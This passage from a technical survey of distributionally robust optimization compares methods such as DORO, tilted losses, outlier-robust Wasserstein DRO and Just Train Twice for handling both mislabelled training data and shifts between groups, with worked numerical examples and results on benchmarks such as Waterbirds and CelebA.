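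$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat\theta;P)-\inf_\theta\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta;P)\ \le\ C\,\sigma_{2k}\,\varepsilon^{\,1-\frac{1}{2k}},$$

where $C$ depends on α and $k$. For chi-square DORO, the exponent is $\frac12-\frac1{2k}$ and $k$ must be greater than 1. With a finite fourth moment ($k=2$), the gap shrinks like $\varepsilon^{3/4}$ for CVaR but only like $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ for chi-square DRO, which fits the latter's greater exposure to outliers.

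The second result is a matching lower bound: no method that sees only the contaminated distribution can improve on these rates in general. The proof is worth following because it turns the ambiguity of high loss into a theorem. Take α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, and suppose there are only two models to choose from. Model A has a loss of 0 on 99% of examples and 10 on the other 1%. Model B has a loss of 1 on everything. There are two possibilities:

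- The rare 1% are valid. Then A has a CVaR of 10 × 0.01/0.05 = 2 and B has a CVaR of 1, so B is better by 1.
- The rare 1% are outliers. Then A has a CVaR of 0 on clean data and B still has 1, so A is better by 1.

The training distribution is the same in both cases, so more data can't distinguish them. Whichever model the designer picks is worse by 1 in one of the two cases. Choosing between the models requires further information, such as a group label or an assumption about what bad data look like.

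The third result concerns the worst group directly. If every group makes up at least a fraction α of the clean data and the mean squared loss is at most $\sigma^2$, then

$$\max_g\mathcal{R}_g\ \le\ \max\Big\{3\,\text{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon}\,,\ \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}\Big\},$$

where $\mathcal R_g$ is the loss on clean examples from group $g$ and $\text{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon}$ is the DORO risk on the training data. The argument bounds how much trimming and contamination together can lower CVaR. That amount is at most two thirds of the second term, so if the true CVaR is above the second term, at least a third of it must remain visible in the DORO risk.

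At α = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, the second term is 60 × 0.1005, or about 6.0. The bound is useless at these values because the moment assumption alone gives a tighter one. A group that makes up 5% of the data can have a mean squared loss of at most 20, since anything higher would push the overall mean squared loss above 1. Its average loss is therefore at most √20 ≈ 4.5, however the model was trained.

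The second term is smaller than this trivial bound only when ε is below roughly α/9, which is 0.55% here. For it to fall to 0.69, the loss of a coin flip between two classes, only about one example in 7,500 could be an outlier. A sharper proof could lower the constants, but the improvement is limited because the two-model example has the same α, ε and σ, and no method can rule out a loss of 1 there.

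### Results on three datasets

Zhai and colleagues compared ERM, DRO and DORO on COMPAS with a two-layer network, on CelebA with a standard image network (ResNet-18), and on CivilComments with a pretrained language model (BERT). For CelebA they defined 16 overlapping groups by crossing hair colour with eight attributes, such as "young" and "wavy hair"; blond men are still the smallest group. They chose α, ε and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on held-out data, which requires group labels, so these results do not show how well DORO works without any group information. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

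| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.3% / 68.8% | 95.0% / 53.9% | 92.0% / 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.5% / 68.2% | 82.8% / 66.4% | 89.1% / 63.9% |
| CVaR-DORO | 69.4% / 69.1% | 92.9% / 72.2% | 90.5% / 68.0% |
| Chi-square DRO | 67.9% / 67.3% | 83.9% / 67.8% | 90.1% / 65.6% |
| Chi-square DORO | 69.6% / 69.2% | 82.2% / 68.3% | 90.1% / 67.2% |

DORO had higher worst-group accuracy than the corresponding DRO method in all six comparisons. The strongest result was on CelebA, where CVaR-DORO beat CVaR by 5.7 points in worst-group accuracy and 10 points in average accuracy. Chi-square DORO gained only 0.6 points in worst-group accuracy there, well within the variation between runs, and its average accuracy fell. On CivilComments, the 95% confidence intervals for DRO and DORO overlap, with only five runs per method.

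On COMPAS, DORO clearly recovered the performance lost under DRO but scored only 0.3 to 0.4 points above ERM. The best ε was 0.2, which seems too high to be an estimate of the share of bad data, because it would mean that a fifth of the records are wrong. Many of the dropped examples are probably valid but hard to predict.

Training also became steadier. The next table gives the standard deviation of test accuracy across epochs on CelebA, in percentage points, with ε = 0.01 for both DORO methods.

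| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.7 | 8.6 |
| CVaR | 11.5 | 21.5 |
| CVaR-DORO | 4.0 | 16.8 |
| Chi-square DRO | 8.9 | 19.1 |
| Chi-square DORO | 1.6 | 13.0 |

Trimming removed most of the fluctuation in average accuracy but much less in worst-group accuracy, which still varied about twice as much with CVaR-DORO as with ERM. Some of the remaining fluctuation probably comes from the small, shifting tail, which would be there in clean data too. The measure also counts steady improvement over the epochs as variation, so it overstates the fluctuation for every method.

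### What the best settings suggest

In a separate test on CelebA with α fixed at 0.2, worst-group accuracy first rose with ε and then fell, and both DORO methods did best at ε = 0.005. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that the dataset's real noise level is about 0.005. But the best ε may depend as much on the size of the smallest group as on the amount of noise. Blond men are about 0.85% of the training images, so a batch of 400 has between three and four of them on average. At ε = 0.005, DORO drops two images from such a batch, which would leave some of the blond men in. Dropping four or more could remove them all if they have the highest losses.

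The size of the gain is puzzling too. At α = 0.2, worst-group accuracy was 49.9% for CVaR and 72.2% for CVaR-DORO with ε = 0.005. The only difference is that DORO dropped two images from each batch of 400, and CVaR would have given those two 2.5% of the weight. Their influence may be larger than that late in training, when the network fits most other images and those images' gradients have shrunk. It would help to know which images DORO dropped and how many were mislabeled.

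The best α doesn't match the theory either. The guarantee requires α to be no larger than the smallest group's share of the data, about 0.008. With ε = 0.01, both DORO methods did best at α = 0.25, some 30 times larger, and got worse at 0.3. The theoretical value is impractical because the tail of a 400-image batch would have about three images, making the gradient extremely noisy. But at α = 0.25, the bound doesn't cover blond men. In practice, α and ε control how strongly training concentrates on difficult examples, and the experiments support DORO as a useful heuristic more than they support the theory behind it.

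### A mean that trimming gets wrong

Li and colleagues (2025) object that DORO's algorithm has no convergence guarantee and no bound on its running time. DORO's theorems describe the exact minimizer of the DORO risk, but nothing ensures that sorting the losses and dropping the highest will find it. Their counterexample is mean estimation, a classic problem in robust statistics.

Let the loss be the squared distance from the estimate to a data point, and set α to 1, so that CVaR is just the average. DORO drops the fraction ε of points farthest from the current estimate and moves towards the mean of the rest. The clean points come from a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, so the true mean is zero. The outliers are all at one point, at distance $\sqrt d$ along the first axis. In high dimensions, nearly every clean point is also about $\sqrt d$ from the origin, so distance from the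 origin doesn't distinguish the outliers from the clean points.

Take $d$ = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, which puts the outliers at 100 on the first axis:

1. The mean of all the data is a natural starting point. It lies at 10 on the first axis.
2. From there, the squared distance to the outliers is 90² = 8,100. For clean points it is about 10,100, give or take 140.
3. The outliers are therefore the closest points of all. Dropping the farthest 10% removes only clean points, and the outliers' share of the data rises from 10% to 11.1%.
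4. The mean of the remaining points is at 11.1, farther from the truth than before.

Li and colleagues suggest that repeating this may move the estimate towards the outliers. With these numbers, the estimate stops at about 11.1, because each step sorts the full dataset again and the outliers' share stays the same. That is still slightly worse than not trimming.

A better search algorithm would not help in this case, because the exact minimizer of the DORO risk also keeps the outliers. All the points have a squared length of about 10,000, so the average squared distance of any retained set from its own mean is about 10,000 minus the squared length of that mean. Dropping the outliers gives a mean of zero and a risk of 10,000, while keeping them gives a risk of 10,000 − 11.1² ≈ 9,877. The problem is using loss to choose which points to discard.

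The example is consistent with the theorem. In it, σ is about 10,000, the typical size of the loss, so the bound on the excess loss is roughly 6,700, and the actual excess is 123. But the example shows that the bound guarantees little when the loss grows with the dimension.

Li and colleagues trace this weakness to DORO's moment assumption, which concerns the loss rather than the data, as is usual in robust statistics. For squared distance, a finite second moment of the loss amounts to a finite fourth moment of the data. DORO's bound then implies an error in the estimated mean of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, whereas known methods achieve $\varepsilon^{3/4}$ under the same condition. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants, these errors are 0.32 and 0.03. The lower bound of Zhai and colleagues still holds because it covers problems that lack the extra structure of mean estimation.

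That structure provides information that the loss does not. The contaminated data have a variance of about 900 along the first axis, where clean data would have a variance of 1. Standard robust estimators find directions with unusually high variance and reduce the weight of the points responsible. Li and colleagues build their alternative to DORO on such an estimator.

### Tilting up between groups and down within them

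DORO ranks all examples by loss on one scale, so it may discard valid examples from a neglected group along with outliers from other groups. If the groups are known, a method can pursue the two goals separately by raising the weight of groups with high losses and lowering the weight of examples whose loss is high for their group.

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, do this with a single formula applied twice. The tilted loss replaces the average by

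$$\tilde{\mathcal R}(t;\theta)=\frac1t\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{t\,\ell_i}\Big),$$

where the number $t$ is the tilt. As $t$ approaches 0, this becomes the average loss. As $t$ goes to plus or minus infinity, it becomes the highest or the lowest loss. The gradient is a weighted average of the example gradients, with weights proportional to $e^{t\ell_i}$, so a positive tilt emphasises high losses and a negative tilt suppresses them smoothly, without a cut-off.

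A single tilt cannot both upweight minority examples and downweight outliers. In the 1,000-example dataset with outliers at a loss of 5.0, $t=2$ gives the ten outliers 98% of the weight. With $t=-2$ their weight is close to zero, but each minority example gets only about 2% of the weight of a majority example.

The hierarchical version first computes a tilted loss $\tilde{\mathcal R}_g(\tau)$ within each group, with its own tilt τ, and then combines the groups:

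$$\tilde J(t,\tau;\theta)=\frac1t\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_g n_g\,e^{t\,\tilde{\mathcal R}_g(\tau;\theta)}\Big),$$

where $n_g$ is the size of group $g$. A negative τ suppresses outliers within groups, and a positive $t$ favours groups that are doing badly. The weight of a group is proportional to $n_g e^{t\tilde{\mathcal R}_g}$, as *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) derives.

With τ = −2 and $t$ = 2, the majority's tilted loss is about 0.11 and the minority's is 2.0, so the minority has 70% of the total weight. The ten outliers in the majority have almost none. When their loss is 1.5, the case in which trimming removed minority examples, they still have only about 0.02% of the total weight, against 19% under DORO, because their loss is far above the 0.1 of other majority examples.

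This still assumes that outliers have higher losses than valid examples, but only within their own group. If wrong class labels move the ten outliers into the minority group and their loss is 5.0, the negative tilt gives them 0.05% of that group's weight. If their loss is 1.5, they get 35% of the weight, twice their share of the group's examples, because the tilt gives more weight to lower losses and the valid examples have a loss of 2.0.

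Most published experiments test the two tilts separately or on simple groups. Li, Beirami and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with random label noise and a fixed tilt of −2. At 40% noise, test accuracy was 71.9% for ERM, 76.8% with the tilt and 82.0% for ERM trained only on the clean examples. At 20% noise, the tilt beat ERM by two points, but an existing noise-resistant loss did slightly better. These experiments have no minority group to protect, so they show only that a negative tilt resists random label noise.

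For the combined problem, *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Multi-Level Compositional Optimization* (2022) used classes as the groups on four small datasets, with nearly 30% of the labels reshuffled and one class 20 times rarer than the other. Its algorithm had the highest accuracy both overall and on the rare class. But the paper aimed to find a better optimizer for such objectives, so its results are weaker evidence about whether this objective is the right one.

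Using classes as groups is convenient because every training set includes class labels, but it protects only rare classes. On Waterbirds, it would put the 56 waterbirds on land in the same group as the 1,057 waterbirds on water. If their losses were 2.0 and 0.1 respectively, a within-group tilt of −2 would give each waterbird on land about 2% of the weight of a waterbird on water. Protecting the waterbirds on land would require knowing the background of every training image, or at least having a good guess at it.

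## Separating corrupted training data from shifts at test time

Trimming and tilting both rank examples by loss, so they struggle when outliers have ordinary losses. Li and colleagues, who raised the mean-estimation objection to DORO, start instead from a difference in timing. Outliers get into the data before training, while the shifts that DRO guards against come afterwards:

$$P\ \xrightarrow{\ \text{contamination}\ }\ P_{\text{train}}\ \xrightarrow{\ \text{sampling}\ }\ \hat P_n\ \xrightarrow{\ \text{shift}\ }\ P_{\text{test}}.$$

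$P$ is the clean distribution, $P_{\text{train}}$ includes the outliers, $\hat P_n$ is the finite training dataset, and $P_{\text{test}}$ is the distribution of the data the model is used on. The size of the shift is the distance from $P$ to $P_{\text{test}}$, rather than from $P_{\text{train}}$, because there is no reason to expect new photographs to repeat the labelling mistakes in the training set, even if they show different birds in different places. A larger sample reduces sampling error but not contamination or shift.

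### Why one ambiguity set is not enough

A single ambiguity set around the training data may not handle both corrupted training data and shifts at test time. If the set is wide enough to contain the clean distribution, the worst-case loss over the set is an upper bound on the clean loss, but the worst-case distribution may still include every outlier.

The 1,000 examples include ten with wrong labels (loss 5.0), 50 minority examples (2.0) and 940 others (0.1). Suppose the ambiguity set contains every dataset formed by deleting ten of them. One of these datasets is the clean data, with an average loss of 0.196. The adversary chooses the dataset with the highest average, which keeps all the wrong labels and drops ten examples with a loss of 0.1, for an average of 0.245. This is still an upper bound on the clean average, but the outliers have slightly more weight than under ERM. Ignoring bad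 data requires the optimistic form that Blanchet and colleagues describe instead of this pessimistic one.

Li and colleagues propose two sanity checks for any method that claims to handle both problems:

- If there is no shift, the method should reduce to ordinary robust estimation from contaminated data.
- If there are no outliers, it should reduce to ordinary DRO.

### Moving data instead of reweighting it

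The methods in this section mostly measure shifts with the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a heap of sand, the distance is the least effort needed to reshape one heap into the other, where effort is the amount of sand times how far it moves. Moving 1% of the data by 10 units takes an effort of 0.1, as does moving all of it by 0.1 units. CVaR and chi-square DRO can only reweight examples already in the dataset, but a Wasserstein ambiguity set also contains distributions with new inputs.

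Outliers distort this distance badly. If 1% of the training data lies 1,000 units from everything else, the clean distribution is about 10 units from the training distribution. A set wide enough to include the clean distribution also lets every clean example move by 10 units, so it may cover shifts that would never happen.

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, therefore let a fraction ε of the data change for free before measuring the distance:

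$$W^{\varepsilon}(P_{\text{train}},Q)=\inf_{P'}\big\{W(P',Q)\ :\ P'\text{ differs from }P_{\text{train}}\text{ in at most a fraction }\varepsilon\big\}.$$

The ambiguity set contains every distribution $Q$ that is within distance ρ on this measure and satisfies a limit on how spread out clean data can be. With ε = 0 and no limit on the spread, this is ordinary Wasserstein DRO, so the second check succeeds.

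The first check is where the dispute lies. Li and colleagues set ρ to zero and drop the condition on spread. The adversary can then replace any fraction ε of the data, and its best move is to remove the lowest losses and put their weight on the worst point imaginable. The objective becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\text{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon}+\varepsilon\,\sup_z\ell(z),$$

which is infinite for an unbounded loss. For computation, Nietert and colleagues use a version in which the free change is only a deletion. Its limit is plain CVaR at α = 1 − ε, the average over the worst 99% of examples when ε is 0.01. This is the 0.245 of the example above. Li and colleagues object that CVaR is sensitive to outliers. At this α the amplification is tiny, since the outliers' share rises only from 1% to 1.01%. The more serious problem is that this is the reverse of trimming: it discards the lowest losses and is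 hardly different from ERM.

But the condition on spread is part of the method as Nietert and colleagues define it, and it does most of the work against outliers. Their computable version limits the mean squared distance from a centre $z_0$, a rough trimmed mean of the data, to $\sigma^2$. With ρ = 0, the worst case is

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\sigma^2+\text{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon}\big[\ell(z)-\lambda\|z-z_0\|^2\big]\Big\}.$$

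Subtracting $\lambda\|z-z_0\|^2$ pushes distant examples to the bottom of the ranking, where CVaR ignores them. Suppose clean examples are about 3 units from the centre, ten outliers in a dataset of 1,000 are 100 units away, and $\sigma^2$ is 15. If the adversary keeps all the outliers, the mean squared distance is about 110, well above $\sigma^2$, so it has to use nearly all its deletions on them. λ falls to zero, giving plain CVaR, only as σ goes to infinity. The condition depends on an example's position, so it doesn't help with a mislabelled photograph whose image is ordinary.

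Nietert and colleagues claim a guarantee for the loss on clean data. If the loss of the best model changes by at most $\Lambda$ per unit of distance, and clean data has a variance of at most 1 in every direction, the excess loss is at most of order

$$\Lambda\big(\rho+\sqrt{d\,\varepsilon}\big)$$

in $d$ dimensions, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. Li and colleagues criticise the dependence on dimension. At $d$ = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the second term is 10Λ. However, Nietert and colleagues also show that $d$ can be replaced by $k$ when the best model's loss depends on only $k$ linear combinations of the data. For a linear model $k$ is 1, so the term is 0.1Λ. Sampling error is harder to avoid. The general bound on it shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$, so in ten dimensions, halving it takes about 1,000 times as much data, though well-behaved problems need less.

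The guarantee also concerns a different task from the one in the sequence above. Nietert and colleagues treat both the small movements and the outliers as damage to the training data, and they evaluate the model on $P$ itself. Li and colleagues use the same ambiguity set to describe a test distribution that has both shifted and gained outliers.

Nietert and colleagues tested their method on small simulated problems. In one, they fitted a linear regression in ten dimensions to at most 100 examples, a tenth of which had inputs eight times too large and targets with the wrong sign. The method had a low excess loss when the assumed ε was at least the true value. They chose these outliers to break ordinary Wasserstein DRO, and a condition on spread can easily exclude them because they are unusually large.

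### A soft penalty and a function that marks outliers

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-Robust Distributionally Robust Optimization via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, object that the method of Nietert and colleagues depends on a good estimate of ε and becomes slow on large datasets. They replace the fixed fraction ε with a penalty on changes to the training data. To turn the training data into another distribution, they first reweight the examples, with a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much the weights change), and then move them, with a penalty equal to the Wasserstein distance.

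On its own this does not remove outliers, because the contaminated data itself is still in the ambiguity set at no cost. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a function $h$ from the loss, which the user designs to be large on outliers. One option is the distance from an estimate of the clean mean. The version they solve puts a price λ on the total distance instead of a limit:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda\beta}\,\sup_{z}\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-h(z)-\lambda\,c(z,z_i)\big\}\Big),$$

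where $c(z,z_i)$ is the cost of moving example $z_i$ to $z$.

With $h=0$ and a very large β, reweighting is penalized too heavily to matter, and the objective is equivalent to the penalized form of Wasserstein DRO. The second check succeeds at those settings. The first check uses a λ large enough to rule out movement, with λβ held at 1. Each example's weight is then proportional to $e^{\ell_i-h_i}$, a positive tilt corrected by $h$. Without the correction, a mislabelled example with a loss of 5.0 has about 134 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.1. If $h$ is 10 on the mislabelled example and 0 on the other, the ratio drops to 0.006.

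So the method resists outliers only as well as $h$ identifies them. Wang and colleagues found that without this prior knowledge, it can do worse than traditional DRO. In their experiments, a suitable $h$ improved resistance to outliers, but Li and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues do not prove a bound on the estimation error. A distance-based $h$ also risks treating a valid minority group as outliers, because the group may lie far from the overall mean.

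### The shift as a penalty on the parameters

Li and colleagues centre the ambiguity set on the clean distribution, although nobody observes it:

$$\min_w\ \sup_{Q:\,W(P,Q)\le\rho}L(w,Q).$$

The training data is a sample from $P$ in which an adversary has inspected the examples and replaced a fraction ε of them with arbitrary ones. The model is a generalized linear model, meaning its loss depends on the input only through a score $w\cdot x$. The loss must be convex in the score and change by at most ζ when the score changes by 1. Logistic regression meets these conditions with ζ = 1. The shift can move inputs but not change class labels.

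Under these conditions an earlier result turns the worst case into a simple formula:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W(P,Q)\le\rho}L(w,Q)=L(w,P)+\rho\,\zeta\,\|w\|.$$

Moving an input by a distance $t$ changes its score by at most $\|w\|t$ and its loss by at most $\zeta\|w\|t$. The average distance moved is at most ρ, so the average loss rises by at most $\rho\zeta\|w\|$. The adversary can get arbitrarily close to this limit by moving a tiny fraction of inputs very far in the most harmful direction. With ρ = 0.1, ζ = 1 and $\|w\|=3$, the shift can raise the average loss by up to 0.3.

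The penalty contains no data, so outliers cannot affect it. Contamination affects only the average loss, and estimating that is an ordinary robust estimation problem. As expected, the penalty disappears when ρ is zero, and the problem becomes ordinary Wasserstein DRO when ε is zero.

### Robust means inside the training loop

The gradient of the average loss is also an average. For each example, it is the input $x_i$ multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to the score. A single huge input can ruin an ordinary average, so Li and colleagues use a robust estimate of the mean:

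1. Give all points equal weight, then compute their weighted mean and covariance.
2. Find the direction in which the points vary most.
3. Score each point by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
4. Reduce the weights of the highest-scoring points in proportion to their scores, so that the top point's weight becomes zero.
5. Repeat until the total weight removed exceeds twice the assumed contamination rate.

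This works on the data where DORO failed, in which all the outliers were far out on the first axis. With enough data, that axis is the direction of greatest variance. Each outlier scores about 8,100 along it and a typical clean point about 100, so the first round removes every outlier.

A primal-dual algorithm puts this estimator to use. It keeps the model's parameters $w$ and, for each example, a number $\alpha_i$ that stands for the slope of the loss. Each round has four steps:

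1. Extrapolate each $\alpha_i$ slightly, using its last two values.
2. Compute a robust mean of the products $\alpha_i x_i$.
3. Update $w$ using this mean and the penalty, with an extra term that keeps $w$ near its previous value.
4. Update each $\alpha_i$ using the new $w$ and the raw data, outliers included.

The final model is a weighted average of $w$ over the rounds. A bad example can corrupt only its own $\alpha_i$, so the same small fraction of products is bad in every round, and the robust mean limits their influence. The proof also has to show that the estimator still works on clean inputs multiplied by bounded numbers. This must hold for any such numbers, because they depend on all the earlier rounds.

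With roughly $d/\varepsilon$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the parameters, the worst-case loss of the trained model exceeds the best achievable by at most

$$O\big(\sigma\,\zeta\,\|w^*\|\,\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big),$$

where $w^*$ is the best model and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of clean inputs in every direction. The error does not grow with the dimension when these quantities stay fixed. It does fall slowly with ε: cutting the contamination rate from 1% to 0.01% makes the bound ten times smaller.

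The theorem needs no assumption about the labels. A wrong label can change the slope on its example, but the slope is never larger than ζ, so a small number of wrong labels on ordinary inputs has a limited effect. The algorithm may not detect these labels, and a mislabelled meadowlark with ordinary features would probably stay in the training set.

The guarantee offers little protection to minority groups. The robust mean in the training loop assumes a contamination rate of 2ε to allow for some extreme clean inputs, so at ε = 0.01 it removes about 4% of the weight, more than three times the share of waterbirds on land. If the products $\alpha_i x_i$ for these images stand out, they could be among the points that lose weight. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it concerns the average loss after inputs move, not the loss on each group. A test set of only waterbirds on land is outside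 the ambiguity set for any ρ, since about 77% of the training images are landbirds and the shift cannot change their labels. The protection against shift is just a penalty on $\|w\|$, and in the earlier Waterbirds experiments a strong parameter penalty made ERM worse on the smallest group. The theorem also doesn't cover deep networks, whose losses are not convex in the parameters.

### Groups with arbitrary label noise

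*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly studies shifts in group proportions for a single neuron, a model slightly more complex than a linear one. The neuron computes $s(w\cdot x)$, where $s$ is a fixed function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Fitting it with squared loss is already a non-convex problem. The aim is to minimize the worst loss over mixtures of $K$ known groups, with an optional penalty for moving away from equal group weights.

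The labels can be wrong in any way, but the inputs must be well behaved in every group. Extreme values must be exponentially rare. There is also a margin condition: for any direction $w$, the inputs well to the positive side of it must still vary in all directions. Given about $d/\tau^2$ examples from each group, the algorithm finds parameters $\hat w$ with

$$\|\hat w-w^*\|^2\ \le\ C\cdot\text{OPT}+\tau,$$

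where $w^*$ is the best neuron for the group objective, OPT is its squared loss on its worst group, $C$ is a constant and τ is a chosen tolerance. A similar bound holds for the loss under the group weights that are worst for $w^*$. The constant factor is unavoidable for a fast algorithm. Even with one group and normally distributed inputs, matching the best neuron's loss to within a small error takes more than polynomial time.

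If some neuron fits every group perfectly, OPT is zero and the algorithm recovers that neuron to within the tolerance. Otherwise, label noise in one group can loosen the guarantee for all of them. For example, if 1% of one group's labels are off by 10, a neuron that is otherwise perfect has a squared loss of 1 on that group. The target $w^*$ is also the best neuron for the noisy groups, so the algorithm doesn't remove group DRO's tendency to concentrate on a noisy group. It can, however, solve such an objective approximately despite the noise.

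An earlier paper, *Learning a Single Neuron Robustly to Distributional Shifts and Adversarial Label Noise* (2024), used a chi-square penalty and let the adversary reweight individual examples. Cao and colleagues don't need its restrictions on the fourth moment of the loss or its minimum penalty strength, but they need group labels. They also report promising results from using their group-weight update rule to train language models, though the theorem doesn't apply there.

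### Shifts inside a minority group

Group DRO assumes that the training examples in each group represent that group at test time. With only 56 waterbirds on land, this is doubtful. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, enlarge the ambiguity set so that the groups themselves can change as well as their proportions. Within group $g$, every example can move by up to

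$$r_g=\frac{r}{\sqrt{n_g}},$$

where $n_g$ is the group's size and $r$ is a setting. On Waterbirds, this lets waterbirds on land move 7.9 times as far as landbirds on land. Distance is measured between the network's internal features just before its final layer, because distances between raw pixels mean little, and class labels stay fixed.

Each training step draws a group and an example from it. It then moves the example's features one gradient step to raise the loss, pulling them back if they go farther than $r_g$. The loss on the moved features updates the group's weight as in group DRO, and the model takes a gradient step on those features.

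To test the method, Jo and colleagues created shifts in the smallest groups. On Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in the training set and all seabirds in the test set. On CelebA, the blond men wore glasses only in the test set. On a set of coloured handwritten digits, they rotated one group's test images by 90 degrees. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs.

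| Dataset | Group DRO | Hierarchical set |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, original | 73.1% | 73.6% |
| Coloured digits, shifted | 65.9% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds, original | 90.6% | 90.8% |
| Waterbirds, shifted | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| Waterbirds, corrected labels | 94.1% | 95.1% |
| CelebA, original | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| CelebA, shifted | 59.8% | 72.1% |

The gain of 12.3 points on shifted CelebA is large compared with the variation between runs. The method makes little difference on the original datasets. Both methods did better on shifted Waterbirds than on the original, which Jo and colleagues attribute to three landbird species that the dataset labels as waterbirds (*Peel, Don't Whack* counts two). Correcting the labels raised group DRO's accuracy by 3.5 points, far more than the larger ambiguity set did, although some of that increase may come from fixing the test labels.

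The method has no step for removing outliers, and its ambiguity set surrounds the contaminated data. Enlarging this set has a mixed effect on how much harm outliers do. Suppose the loss is logistic and moving the features can lower an example's score for its recorded label by 1. The loss of a correctly labelled example with a score of 4 then rises from 0.02 to 0.05, while the loss of a mislabelled example with a score of −4 rises from 4.02 to 5.01. Wrong labels therefore raise a group's loss by more than before, and group DRO responds by giving the whole group more weight. This matters most in small groups, where $r_g$ is largest.

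Within the group, however, the move reduces the mislabelled example's influence on the gradient relative to the correct one. Measured by the slope of the loss, its influence falls from 55 times that of the correct example to 21 times, because its slope was already near the maximum. As in group DRO, the adversary also cannot single out examples within a group.

Label errors may reduce the method's benefit. On Waterbirds, its advantage over group DRO was 0.2 points with the original labels and 1.0 with the corrected ones. With three runs and standard deviations of up to 0.6 points, that difference could be due to chance. A more direct test would be to add known amounts of label noise to the smallest group while varying $r$.

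## Upweighting the examples a first model gets wrong

Group DRO and its extensions need to know which group every training example belongs to. One approach that doesn't need these labels is to train a model, note which training examples it misclassifies, and give those examples more weight when training a second model. If the first model has learned the spurious correlation, most of its errors should fall on minority groups, so the errors can stand in for group labels. But a model that has learned the task will also disagree with incorrect labels, so mislabeled examples get more weight too.

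### Just train twice

The simplest version is "just train twice" (JTT), which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, describe as follows:

1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of epochs.
2. Collect the error set $E$, the training examples that this network misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set with λ copies of each example in $E$ and one copy of every other example.
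4. Train a second network on it with ERM.

The second network therefore minimizes

$$\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell_i+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell_i.$$

The first network has to stop training early because a large network eventually fits every training image, which would leave the error set empty. Sagawa and colleagues found that early stopping also makes ERM fail on nearly all of its worst group in Waterbirds. That failure is useful here because it puts nearly all of the group in the error set. If training stops too early, though, the network makes errors everywhere. When Liu and colleagues varied the first run on Waterbirds from 20 to 100 epochs, the second network did best when the first had trained for 40 to 60.

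The table gives worst-group accuracy on four datasets. Liu and colleagues tuned every method, including ERM, on a validation set with group labels.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | JTT | Group DRO | Share of gap closed by JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 75.9% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 64.4% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 68.0% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 48% |
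| CivilComments | 57.4% | 60.5% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 95% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO without group labels on the training data. Its average accuracy was 4.2 points below that of the best method on each dataset.

### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues report enough figures to work out roughly which Waterbirds images were in the error set and how much weight each group had in the second run, where λ was 100.

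| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share of training images | Share of weight in second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73% | 13% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 1% | 16% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22% | 48% |

Fewer than half of the roughly 258 images in the error set come from the minority groups. The largest group is waterbirds on water, where the background matches the correct label. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first network misclassifies these images because waterbirds are the rarer class. The images are still useful, since removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%.

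JTT works here because the new weights remove most of the spurious correlation. Classifying by background alone is correct for 95% of the original training images but only about 61% of the reweighted data. The specific images chosen from each group have little effect. When Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by just 0.7 points.

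On CivilComments, JTT mostly rebalanced the two classes. Toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mentioned, and non-toxic comments were less than a tenth as common. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary class balancing does about as well as group DRO on this dataset. On MultiNLI, the worst group made up 1.0% of the training data and only 2.2% of the error set, which may be why JTT gained least there.

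CVaR also upweights examples with high losses, but it chooses them again at every step. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of such updates by recomputing JTT's error set during the second run. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.6% with updates every 50 epochs, 86.8% with updates every 30, 72.1% with updates every 20 and 77.1% with updates every 10. In CVaR training, the share of waterbirds on land among the upweighted images fluctuated between 1% and 10%, while under JTT it stayed at 19%. A fixed error set avoids the changes in upweighted examples that make CVaR unstable, but any mislabelled image in the set stays there.

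### Other signals and cheaper retraining

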